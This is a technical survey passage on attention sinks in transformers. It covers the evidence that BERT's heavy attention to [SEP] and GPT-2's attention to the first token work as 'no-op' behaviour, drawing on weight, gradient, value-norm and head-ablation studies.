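# No-op attention in BERT and attention sinks in decoder language models

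## Attention heads, softmax and special tokens

An attention sink is an input token that receives a large share of a transformer's attention although it carries little information relevant to the text. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and attention moves information from one token's position to another's. In June 2019, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) described the attention of Google's BERT model to a separator token, and *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) described the attention of OpenAI's GPT-2 to the first token. The name "attention sink" dates from 2023. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists sinks in text, image and mixed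 models.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. The details of what an attention head computes determine whether that is right and whether the same holds for GPT-style models.

### What a head computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Each of its layers contains several attention heads that run in parallel. The BERT model that Clark and colleagues studied has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. The model keeps a vector at each position, which starts as a representation of the token there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so at any depth it equals the original representation plus the outputs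 of all earlier layers.

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes a search, the key is a label to compare with the search, and the value is the content that the head reads when the two agree. The score of position *j* for position *i* is the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key, divided by the square root of their length *d*:

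$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is the softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and for each position *i* the weights sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the result by a further learned matrix, the output projection:

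$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Both sums run over the positions that *i* may attend to. The output projection maps the average back to the full dimension of the residual stream, and the model adds the result, $o_i$, to the stream at position *i*.

Vaswani and colleagues wrote the last step differently, joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results. The natural measure of how much one head adds at one position is therefore the norm (length) of $o_i$. If the norm is close to zero, the head has barely changed the residual stream. The running-sum description fits most recent decoders best, because they normalise only the copy of the stream that a layer reads, whereas the original transformer and BERT rescale the sum itself after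 each addition.

Queries and keys determine which tokens an attention head reads from, while values and the output projection determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. A token can therefore have both a value vector close to zero and a key that scores high against almost every query.

### BERT, GPT-style decoders and their special tokens

BERT is an encoder, so every position can attend to every other. Devlin et al. (2018) trained it on two tasks. For the main task, they picked 15% of the tokens at random and had the model predict the originals. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a placeholder and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. For the second task, the model received two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the source text. It did in half of the cases; in the other half,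 the second passage came from elsewhere in the corpus.

GPT-style models are decoders, which learn to predict the next token at every position. This would be trivial if a position could attend to the next token, so a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get no weight. The first position can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1, the second can attend to itself and the first, and so on. Every token in BERT is visible to the whole sequence, but in a decoder, as Su and colleagues note, only the initial tokens are.

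Devlin and colleagues gave the smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, and they describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the mask. The models also differ in their training tasks, training text and special tokens, which are tokens that preprocessing adds to the text. A difference between sinks in BERT and sinks in GPT-2 could come from any of these differences, so comparing the models doesn't fully isolate the effect of the mask.

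A BERT input opens with [CLS], short for "classification", followed by the first passage, a [SEP] ("separator"), the second passage and another [SEP]. BERT uses the final vector at [CLS] to predict whether the passages belong together. Clark and colleagues point out that both tokens appear in every input and that the masking procedure never hides them. The first GPT also had a separator and a classification token, but Devlin and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced them only during fine-tuning, after the main training.

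Special tokens are less standardized in decoders. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), developers usually join all training documents together and cut the result into chunks of fixed length. They mark the boundary between documents with a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) before each document or an end-of-sequence token after it, and one of the two is normally enough. A chunk can begin anywhere in a document, so the first position often holds an ordinary word during training. If a model has no BOS, the end-of-sequence token takes its place when the model generates text, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Meta's Llama 2 always receives a BOS first, as *From Attention to Activation* (2024) notes. The first token is therefore a BOS in some models but not in others, and it can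 be a sink without being a BOS.

### How a head can add little

Suppose a head links verbs to their objects, and the current token is a comma. The head has nothing useful to contribute, but softmax still makes its attention weights sum to 1. Subtracting 5, or even 500, from every score leaves the weights unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula shrink by the same factor. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) uses this property to prove that, with standard softmax, a near-zero contribution must come from how the head divides the weight among real tokens.

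One way is for the value vectors to cancel. Three value vectors of equal length that point 120 degrees apart in a plane average to zero under equal weights. This is fragile, because if the vectors have norm 4 and one is replaced with its opposite, the norm of the average jumps from 0 to about 2.7. Averaging over a long text can have a similar but weaker effect, since a hundred vectors of norm 4 at right angles to one another average to a vector of norm 0.4. But a decoder position near the start of a text has few tokens to average over, and value vectors that share a direction do not cancel along it.

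A head could also have small value vectors for every token. Its output would then be small whatever its attention weights, because a weighted average of small vectors is small. However, the output would be small at every position that attends to those tokens, including positions where the head's function applies.

That leaves one token with a high score and a small value. The head can give this token nearly all of its weight when no other token matches, and can still read full-sized values from other tokens when they do match. Barbero and colleagues call the result an "approximate no-op". Several tokens with small values would work equally well.

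In a small example, three content tokens each score 0 and have value vectors of norm 4, measured after the output projection, while a fourth token scores 6 and has a value vector of norm 0.1. Since e^6 is about 403 and e^0 is 1, the fourth token's weight is about 403/406, or 0.993, and the three content tokens share the remaining 0.007. The output norm is then at most 0.993 × 0.1 + 0.007 × 4, or about 0.13. Without the fourth token, each content token would get a third of the weight, and the output norm could reach 4 if their value vectors pointed the same way.

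Now let one content token match the query and score 10. Its exponential is about 22,000, which swamps the fourth token's 403.

| Situation | Weight on content tokens | Weight on fourth token | Output norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three content tokens alone, all scoring 0 | 0.333 each | none | up to 4 |
| Fourth token present, scoring 6 | 0.002 each | 0.993 | at most 0.13 |
| Fourth token present, one content token scoring 10 | 0.98 on the matching token | 0.02 | about 3.9 |

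The fourth token removes about 2% of the head's output when there is a match and about 97% of the possible output when there isn't. The token itself can stay the same in both cases. Its score of 6 acts as a threshold that a content token's score must exceed for the head to produce much output.

The reasoning also runs backwards. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound on the value vector of a token that takes a share of at least 1 − ε of the weight. If the head's output norm is at most δ and no value vector is longer than *V*, then

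$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

In the example, ε is 0.007, *V* is 4 and δ is 0.13, so the fourth token's value norm is at most 0.16. When one token has almost all the weight, the others have too little to cancel that token's contribution, so a head with a strong sink and a small output must have a small value norm at the sink.

None of this shows that training would find such a solution. Fesser and colleagues tested this by training a single head on random vectors. The head had to output zero for vectors on one side of a fixed plane and return all others unchanged. Across their runs, training settled on a token with a near-zero value and did not use cancellation. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) sets a similar task for a decoder, which must output the average of the preceding tokens at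 one trigger token and zero everywhere else. Both tasks require a nonzero output in some cases and zero in others, so a head cannot solve them by making all values small. Neither task measures how often heads in real language models need to switch in this way.

### The pattern and its proposed function

The term "attention sink" describes a pattern in the attention weights, while calling a head a "no-op" is a claim about how its output affects the rest of the model. Much of the literature conflates the two, sometimes in the definition of a sink. Su and colleagues, for example, require a sink token both to receive high weight and to contribute little in meaning or to the task. Gu and colleagues use only the weights, counting a head as having a sink if its average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.3. Fesser and colleagues also define a sink by its weight,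 explicitly without assuming a mechanism. The weights-only definition is more useful here because it leaves the no-op claim open to testing.

In the example, the same attention pattern could occur without the head performing a no-op. If the fourth token's value norm were 4 instead of 0.1 and the scores stayed the same, that token would still receive an attention weight of 0.993, but the head would add nearly the same vector, with a norm close to 4, at every position where nothing else matches. Fesser and colleagues call this "broadcast", and found both kinds of sink in a single pretrained image model, DINOv2-G. The sinks in its early and middle layers had value norms below a fifth of the ordinary level. Deeper layers had sinks with ordinary value norms, whose heads added almost the same vector at every position.

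They then intervened on the sinks in pretrained image models. Setting a sink's value to zero barely changed the model's final representations for low-value sinks but changed them substantially for broadcast sinks. Replacing the value with one from a different image had a much smaller effect, even for broadcast sinks, which suggests that those heads mostly add a constant that carries little information about the particular image. These results show that a head can attend to a sink without being a no-op, but image transformers have no causal mask, so the results don't show how often this happens in language models. For models that read both images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) reports that earlier work has interpreted the sink both as an implicit no-op and as a carrier of global information that shapes what the model generates.

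A head can also be inactive without having an attention sink on the first token. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 decoder models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Some of their measures used attention weights, and others used the norms of value vectors or head outputs. For each input, they set the outputs of the flagged heads to zero and checked the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. Looking only for a sink on the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. The average norm of a head's output, relative to the other heads in its layer, was the best measure for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three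 for 13.

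## BERT's attention to [SEP] and GPT-2's attention to the first token in 2019

Researchers first saw both patterns in pictures of attention weights. Early in 2019, Jesse Vig adapted a visualization tool to BERT. The tool draws a line between two tokens for each attention weight, with thicker lines for larger weights. Vig (2019) described six patterns in *Deconstructing BERT*. In one of them, a head puts most of its weight on [SEP] or [CLS]. Vig suggested that such heads might pass information about the whole sentence to the individual words, but called all of the interpretations preliminary. For this suggestion to be right, the vector at [SEP] would have to hold some kind of summary.

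In a follow-up post, *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2* (2019), Vig examined how one head in layer 7 concentrates on [SEP]. Queries and keys in BERT have 64 coordinates each. In the keys of the two [SEP] tokens, a few coordinates were strongly positive or negative and most of the rest were close to zero. The queries of ordinary words matched the [SEP] keys along those few coordinates, so every word scored high with [SEP]. A head that attends to the next word used far more coordinates, and different ones at different positions, because picking out one position from as many as 512 is much harder than always matching the same token. Vig visualized only queries and keys, so the post could not settle whether the head read a summary at [SEP] or almost nothing.

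### What Clark and colleagues measured

In June 2019 Clark and colleagues averaged BERT's attention over a corpus instead of examining individual pictures of it. They ran BERT-base on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, each made up of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long. They kept the format used to train BERT but did not mask any words. For each of the 144 heads, they calculated the average share of attention that went to each type of token.

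Heads in BERT's early layers attended most to [CLS], those in middle layers to [SEP], and those in deep layers to periods and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. Most segments had the full 128 tokens, two of which were [SEP], so a head that spread its attention evenly would have given [SEP] 1/64 of it. The measured share was more than 32 times as large. Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in the uncased version of BERT, which reads text without capital letters, and concluded that the cause was systematic rather than an accident of one training run.

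In four other heads, more than half of the attention went to the previous token, and in five, more than half went to the next one. Some heads in the lower layers had attention spread so widely that no token got more than about 10%.

Clark and colleagues suggested that heads may attend to these tokens because they are reliably available. [SEP] and [CLS] are always present, and periods and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". They did not test this explanation, for example by training a BERT without separators.

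### The argument for a no-op

Vig suggested that [SEP] gathers information about its segment for other heads to read. If so, heads processing [SEP] would have to attend broadly over the segment. Clark and colleagues found that more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] positions instead went to that same [SEP] or the other one.

This is good evidence that [SEP] doesn't collect a summary through attention, though it isn't quite conclusive, because the remaining few percent could add up over a dozen layers. BERT's [CLS] token does gather information, and its attention is broader. In the last layer, the attention from [CLS] had an average entropy of 3.89 nats. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread, and an even spread over about 49 tokens would give the same value. Clark and colleagues connect this broad attention with the role of [CLS] in BERT's second training task, which calls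 for a summary of the input.

Heads with a recognizable function provide further evidence. In head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10), the object of a verb attends to the verb. On newspaper text with hand-annotated grammar, an object's verb received the most attention from it in 86.8% of cases, compared with 40.0% accuracy for a rule that always picks the word two places earlier. Words that are not nouns, and so can't be objects, mostly attended to [SEP] in this head, as one would expect if attention to [SEP] were a no-op for when the head's function does not apply.

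Clark and colleagues call this part of their analysis qualitative. They show example sentences but don't count how many heads switch in this way or measure how reliably they do it. The analysis also covers only where the attention goes, so it can't distinguish a no-op from a broadcast, in which the head adds a full-sized vector from [SEP]. At this point in the paper, they "speculate" that attention to special tokens might serve as a sort of no-op.

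BERT is trained to reduce its loss, which measures its error in predicting masked words. Clark and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to each attention weight, meaning how fast the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. The gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small from layer 5 onward, which is also where attention to [SEP] becomes high. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs.

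This is the strongest step, because it covers the whole model and measures an effect instead of a pattern. How much it establishes depends on what the gradient contains. In the notation for a head's output, with *L* for the loss,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot W_O v_j$$

The gradient is the dot product of two vectors: the sensitivity of the loss to the head's output at position *i*, and the value vector of token *j* after the output projection. It is small if the value vector is short, as a strict no-op requires. It is also small if the value vector is long but points in a direction that has no effect on later layers, or if the loss hardly depends on that head at that position. Clark and colleagues did not measure the lengths of the value vectors, but other researchers did in 2020.

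The formula also changes one attention weight while holding the others fixed, but under softmax, any weight taken from [SEP] must go to other tokens. A small gradient for [SEP] therefore doesn't mean that the head could attend to something else just as well. If the no-op reading is right, moving the weight from [SEP] to ordinary words should make the model perform worse, because the head would add those words' value vectors to the residual stream instead of adding almost nothing.

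The evidence for the other favoured tokens is much thinner. Clark and colleagues speculate about special tokens in general, but their finding about where [SEP] attends and their example of head 8-10 concern only [SEP]. Their gradient plot has one line for [SEP], one for periods and commas, and one for all remaining tokens, but no separate line for [CLS], and they draw a conclusion from it only for [SEP]. Their case for [CLS] rests on its large share of attention in the early layers, but [CLS] also has its own function in training. Their case for punctuation rests mainly on its share of attention in the deep layers and on how common it is.

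### Further evidence from BERT

Two months later, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) reached the same answer for [SEP] by a different calculation. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, they asked whether a head's output determines its attention weights. For a text of *n* tokens, let *A* be the matrix of attention weights and *T* the matrix whose rows are the tokens' projected value vectors. The head's outputs are then the rows of *AT*. Each value vector in BERT-base has 64 coordinates before the projection, so at most 64 rows of *T* can be linearly independent. If *n* is larger than 64, there are at least *n* − 64 independent ways to change a row of *A* without changing the output.

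The new weights must still sum to one, which removes at most one of these ways. They must also stay positive, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough change is always possible. Once a text has more than 65 tokens, then, infinitely many sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output. Brunner and colleagues therefore split the weights into a part that affects the output and a part that *T* cancels, and called the first part effective attention:

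$$A^{\perp} = A - \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)} A$$

Here LN(*T*), the left null space of *T*, contains every combination of weights that *T* turns into zero. A token whose value vector was exactly zero would have no effective attention, however large its attention weight.

Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention on the Wikipedia data that Clark and colleagues had used. The peak at [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared, and so did the sharp peak at punctuation in layers 10 to 12. The loss of the punctuation peak gives the no-op reading of punctuation some support that the 2019 gradient analysis had not provided. But periods and commas generally received more effective attention than [CLS] and [SEP], so the results don't show that attention to punctuation never matters.

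Effective attention is limited as evidence of a no-op because the weight it removes depends partly on text length. In a 128-token text, the projection removes at least half of a token's own weight, averaged across tokens. Some shrinkage at [SEP] would therefore have occurred anyway, though not the loss of the whole peak. In texts of fewer than 64 tokens, Brunner and colleagues found that effective attention and ordinary attention were identical. A [SEP] with a tiny but nonzero value vector would keep all of its effective attention in such a text, even though it would add almost nothing to the head's output. The method detects attention that the other value vectors can cancel or replace, which is related to but distinct from attention that contributes little.

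Removing heads is a more direct test. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) took a larger BERT model further trained on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, and sorted its 384 heads into four groups by where they attended on average. "Vertical" heads put most of their attention on [CLS], [SEP], commas and periods. They are named for the vertical stripe that appears in the attention map, a grid, when a token receives attention from every position. "Diagonal" heads attend to nearby tokens, "dense" heads attend widely, and a mixed group combines the dense and vertical patterns.

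Guan and colleagues then changed one group of heads at a time, without retraining the model. They either set all of the group's attention weights to zero, which disables its heads, or gave every token the same weight. The unmodified model answered 82.85% of the questions correctly.

| Group of heads | Share of all heads | Accuracy with the group silenced | Accuracy with uniform attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
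| Vertical | 13% | 81.42% | 53.17% |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | 73.33% | 9.13% |
| Dense | 26% | 79.92% | 74.68% |
| Diagonal | 26% | 4.59% | 1.27% |

Silencing the vertical heads lowered performance by less than 1.5 percentage points, while making them attend equally to every token lowered it by almost 30. This fits the no-op interpretation, since a head that adds nothing should be easy to remove but harmful if it starts to add the average of all the words. The mixed group, which probably includes heads like 8-10 that attend to special tokens only part of the time, shows the same contrast. Silencing this group still lowered performance by 9.5 points, as expected if those heads also do useful work.

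These numbers have other possible explanations. Silencing the dense heads also caused little loss per head, since there were about twice as many of them and the loss was about twice as large. Uniform attention may hurt the dense heads less because they already attend widely, and any head might do damage when its output becomes very different from what later layers received in training. The experiment also groups four kinds of token together, so it can't separate the effect of [SEP] from that of [CLS] or a comma.

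### Fine-tuning and program code

The Wikipedia measurements are of BERT before fine-tuning. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, studied attention in models fine-tuned on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They labelled some attention maps by hand, trained a neural network to classify the rest, and distinguished five patterns: vertical, diagonal, a mixture of the two, block-shaped and heterogeneous.

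The vertical pattern came almost entirely from attention to [CLS] and [SEP], with [CLS] favoured in early layers and [SEP] in later ones. Clark and colleagues found the same layer pattern on different text. In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) add that fewer than half of the heads had the heterogeneous pattern, the only one of the five that might reflect grammar or meaning in any detail. They also note that after fine-tuning both [SEP] and [CLS] received a lot of attention, in proportions that depended on the task. Fine-tuning commonly puts a classifier on top of [CLS], which trains the model to use that token in a new way. High attention to [CLS] is therefore even weaker evidence of a no-op after fine-tuning than before it.

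Kovaleva and colleagues also manually disabled attention in some heads, and disabling certain heads improved the model's performance. A fine-tuned BERT can therefore do without some of its heads, but this result alone doesn't show that those are the heads that attend to special tokens.

*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) reexamined the same five patterns, using gradients to trace each head's output back to the words of the original input. Heads with a vertical pattern looked much like heterogeneous heads, with words close to the current position usually contributing most. This makes the vertical heads look less like no-ops. By the middle of the network, the vector at each position already mixes information from many tokens, so attention to the [SEP] position can draw on more than the separator. However, tracing the sources of a head's output does not show how large that output is, since even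 a tiny vector can have many sources.

BERT's attention to [SEP] also depends on its training data. In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma, Fard and two co-authors (2022) repeated parts of the 2019 analysis on program code. They could not find a public BERT-base model trained only on code, so they trained one from scratch on about 165,000 Java samples with the comments removed. The model was a cased BERT-base with the original two training tasks, and it reached 94.75% accuracy at predicting whether one piece of code followed another. The finding is easy to misattribute to CodeBERT, an existing model for code, because the study also used it, but CodeBERT appeared only in a separate experiment on recognizing duplicate code.

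In the Java model, a head's average attention to [CLS] or [SEP] ranged from 0 to 0.10, compared with 0 to 0.6 in the English model. Most attention went to identifiers, such as the names of variables and classes, and to Java separators, such as semicolons and braces. Identifiers received 30% to 45% of the attention until layer 11, and separators received the most in the last layer.

The figures are less comparable than those ranges suggest. Sharma and Fard divided the attention to each special token by its number of occurrences, whereas the English figure for [SEP] sums the attention to two tokens per segment. This difference could explain a factor of about two, but not six. The amount of training may also matter, since the English BERT was trained on 3.3 billion tokens and *From Attention to Activation* reports that small GPT-2 models attended less to the first token after short training.

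Despite these reservations, the Java model is a counterexample to the idea that a BERT-style model with separator tokens such as [SEP] will always direct most of its attention to them. It is weaker evidence against the no-op hypothesis, because semicolons and braces appear in nearly all Java code, as periods and commas do in English, and a no-op head could perhaps attend to them instead. Sharma and Fard suggest that identifiers and separators such as these receive so much attention because they are the most frequent tokens in the code. They did not measure gradients or remove any heads, so their results do not show whether the Java model has no-op heads.

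### GPT-2's attention to the first token

Vig had meanwhile extended the visualization tool to GPT-2. In April 2019, two months before Clark and colleagues' BERT analysis, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) displayed many of the model's heads side by side for the input "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy". Many of these heads put all their attention on the first token. Vig described this as a type of "null pattern" that a head produces when the linguistic property it captures is absent from the text.

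Vig also proposed giving the model a dedicated null position to receive this attention. It was unclear whether this would improve performance, but it would make the model easier to interpret, because attention placed on the first word by default would no longer be mixed with attention that concerned the word itself.

Vig and Belinkov measured GPT-2's attention to the first token in a paper posted in June 2019. They used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, like BERT-base. They drew 100,000 sentences from 10,000 articles of English Wikipedia, which was not in GPT-2's training data, and used 10,000 of the sentences for the numerical results. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence. The share was above 97% in some heads and low in the initial layers.

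*From Attention to Activation* notes that GPT-2 does not put a BOS token before its input, so the first token in these experiments was the first word of a Wikipedia sentence or a piece of that word. Unlike [SEP], which is always the same and only marks a boundary, this was an ordinary token that varied from sentence to sentence. GPT-2 must therefore have attended to it because of its position.

Vig and Belinkov wrote that other tokens appeared to focus on the first token by default when no relevant token appeared elsewhere in the sequence. They called this "null attention", and *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019), which describes the visualization tool and came out the same month, uses the same term. They also noted that the heads giving over 97% of their attention to the first token were consistent with recent studies in which researchers had removed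 many heads from transformers with little loss in performance. But they didn't remove heads from GPT-2, measure gradients, or check what a head adds to the residual stream when it attends to the first token.

One of their pictures hints at how the pattern arises. In head 6 of layer 8, which connects items in a list, they marked one coordinate of the queries and keys that helped direct attention to the first token. Other coordinates directed it to the list items. This suggests how one head can perform a function and also attend to the first token by default. Similarly, BERT's queries match the key of [SEP] through a few coordinates.

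Vig and Belinkov studied how attention relates to grammar, and they excluded null attention, the attention to the first token, because they judged it uninformative. The remaining weights no longer summed to one, so they avoided measures that assume a probability distribution. To calculate how widely a head spreads its attention, they rescaled the remaining weights and dropped every position that gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token, because rescaling would have given the small remainder too much influence.

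Their findings about grammar therefore describe less than half of GPT-2's attention. Researchers who studied BERT often left out attention to special tokens too. Rogers and colleagues warned that if this attention does matter when the model runs, conclusions drawn only from attention between words are not justified. Leaving it out is safe only if it really is null, and nobody had yet tested that for GPT-2.

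The pattern also appears in a larger model than GPT-2 small and on text other than Wikipedia sentences. *From Attention to Activation* later evaluated GPT-2 Medium, which has 350 million parameters, on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. The first token received 52% of all attention, a share similar to the earlier measurement. It was also the most attended token in 76% of head-position combinations, so the average does not come from a few extreme heads.

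### How the two papers compare

Both June papers report shares above half, but the shares expected under uniform attention differ. In BERT, the two [SEP] tokens would together receive 1/64 of the attention from every position. In a decoder, the first position can attend only to itself, the second would give the first token half of its attention, the third would give it a third, and so on. Averaged over a sentence of 28 tokens, about the average length in the GPT-2 study, the first token would receive roughly 14%. GPT-2's 57% is thus about four times the uniform share, compared with more than 32 times for [SEP] in BERT's middle layers. This gap reflects the short sentences and the causal mask, and does not by itself mean that the preference is stronger in BERT. Over 1,024 tokens, the same calculation gives the first token only 0.7%.

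| | Clark and colleagues | Vig and Belinkov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | BERT-base, an encoder | GPT-2 small, a decoder |
| Token | [SEP] | First token of the sentence |
| Share of attention | Over half in layers 6 to 10 | 57% on average, over 97% in some heads |
| Share if attention were uniform | About 1.6% | About 14% |
| Explanation | No-op when the head's function does not apply | Default when no relevant token is found |
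| Test made | Attention from [SEP], example heads, loss gradients | None |
| Use made of it | Reported as a finding about BERT | Filtered out before the main analysis |

The difference in use is smaller than it looks in the table. Clark and colleagues also ignored attention to [SEP] and [CLS] when they tested how well individual heads identify grammatical relations, though they report that this did not significantly change the accuracy for most heads.

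The papers by Clark and colleagues and by Vig and Belinkov both appeared in the proceedings of the second BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language. The workshop took place in Florence on August 1, 2019, alongside the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Vig described GPT-2's heavy attention to the first token in April 2019, with an explanation very close to the no-op hypothesis, and measurements for BERT and GPT-2 followed together in June. Later work can give the impression that researchers found this kind of attention in BERT first and in decoders only years afterwards. For example, *From Attention to Activation* cites the BERT paper for the idea that a head can effectively do nothing, but for earlier work on first-token dominance and unusually large activations in decoders, it cites papers from 2022 and 2023, the year in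 which the name "attention sink" appeared.

The two groups seem to have taken little notice of each other's explanation. Clark and colleagues cite Vig's April paper only as a visualization tool for BERT, with observations but no quantitative analysis, and do not mention its null pattern in GPT-2. Vig and Belinkov do not cite Clark and colleagues, and they list extending their analysis to BERT as future work.

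## Small value vectors and the test of the no-op hypothesis in 2020

Clark and colleagues proposed in 2019 that attention to [SEP] is a no-op. They knew how much weight BERT's heads gave the token but not how long its value vectors were. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured those lengths in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), noting that a large weight on [SEP] does not show that a head collects little information.

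### Weight times length

A head averages the value vectors and then applies the output projection. Matrix multiplication is linear, so projecting each vector first and averaging afterwards gives the same result:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O (W_V x_j + b_V)$$

Here $x_j$ is the layer's input vector at position *j*, $W_V$ is the head's value matrix, and $b_V$ is a learned bias that BERT adds to every value vector. Token *j* contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ to the head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the size of this contribution by the vector's norm, $\alpha_{ij} \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of norm 0.1 scores 0.09, less than a token with a weight of 0.05 and a transformed vector of norm 4, which scores 0.2.

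If all transformed vectors had the same norm, this measure would rank tokens exactly as the attention weights do. In BERT-base, the standard deviation of the norm was 22% of the mean in an average head. The norms in the most variable head ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The vectors entering the heads varied less in norm, with a standard deviation of 12% of the mean. Most of the variation therefore comes from the heads' learned matrices, which stretch some directions more than others.

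### The result for BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia segments from the 2019 study. As in that study, [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas received very large attention weights. By the new measure, however, the contributions of all these tokens were generally small. The no-op hypothesis predicts this result for [SEP]. The result also supports a similar interpretation of [CLS] and punctuation, for which there was little evidence in 2019.

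They then calculated the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the norm of its transformed vector. A value of −1 would mean that tokens with larger weights always have shorter vectors.

| Token | Correlation between weight and norm |
| --- | --- |
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

An appendix to the paper gives a different formula, in which the norm already includes the weight. This is probably a mistake. Weights vary far more than norms, so with that formula the weight and the weighted norm would rise together for ordinary tokens, and their correlation could not be close to zero.

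The norm of $f(x_j)$ does not depend on which position is attending, so each [SEP] in a given text has one fixed norm per head. The correlation for [SEP] therefore arises mainly because the heads that attend most to [SEP] also have the shortest vectors there. It does not show that a head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply. The evidence for that claim is still examples such as the verb–object head 8-10.

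Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether BERT has shorter transformed vectors for common words. They ranked words by their frequency in a reconstruction of BERT's training data and found a correlation of 0.75 between rank and norm, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Of about 30,000 words, the period and the comma rank second and third, [SEP] 28th and [CLS] 50th. The short vectors at [SEP] may therefore partly reflect how BERT treats all frequent tokens. But [SEP] is equally frequent for every head, so frequency can't explain why the heads that attend to it most have the shortest vectors for it.

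### Why the gradients were small

Kobayashi and colleagues suggested that short vectors could explain why the 2019 study found such small gradients for attention to [SEP], but they did not derive the link. With the other weights held fixed, the gradient for one weight is the dot product of $f(x_j)$ and $g_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. Its size therefore cannot exceed the product of their lengths:

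$$\left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} \right| \le \lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

If the vector at [SEP] is a fortieth as long as an ordinary one, the limit is a fortieth as large, regardless of the vector's direction. Given the 2020 measurements, there is therefore no need to assume that [SEP] has long vectors pointing in harmless directions, although nobody had yet measured gradients and lengths together.

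If a head instead moves a small weight ε from [SEP] to another token *k*, as softmax requires, the loss changes by about

$$\varepsilon \, g_i \cdot \left( f(x_k) - f(x_{\text{SEP}}) \right)$$

When the vector at [SEP] is short, this is close to $\varepsilon \, g_i \cdot f(x_k)$, which can be large. A small gradient for [SEP] is therefore consistent with the damage Guan and colleagues caused by forcing such heads to attend equally to every token.

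Some studies instead use the gradient of a head's output with respect to its input vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that this gradient has the same weakness as an attention map. In a simple weighted sum of vectors, the derivative with respect to a vector is just its weight, so it doesn't reflect the vector's length.

### Small, constant and zero outputs

If a head's value vectors are short, its output must be small. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains for diffusion language models that, by the triangle inequality, the norm of a head's output is at most the weighted sum of the value norms. A low norm-based measure therefore shows that the head adds little, but a head can also add little when the measure is high, because long vectors can cancel one another.

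However, a small output is not the same as no output. Suppose the transformed vector at [SEP] is the same vector *c* in every text. Because the weights sum to one, the head's output is

$$\alpha_{i,\text{SEP}} \, c + \sum_{k \ne \text{SEP}} \alpha_{ik} f(x_k) = c + \sum_{k \ne \text{SEP}} \alpha_{ik} \left( f(x_k) - c \right)$$

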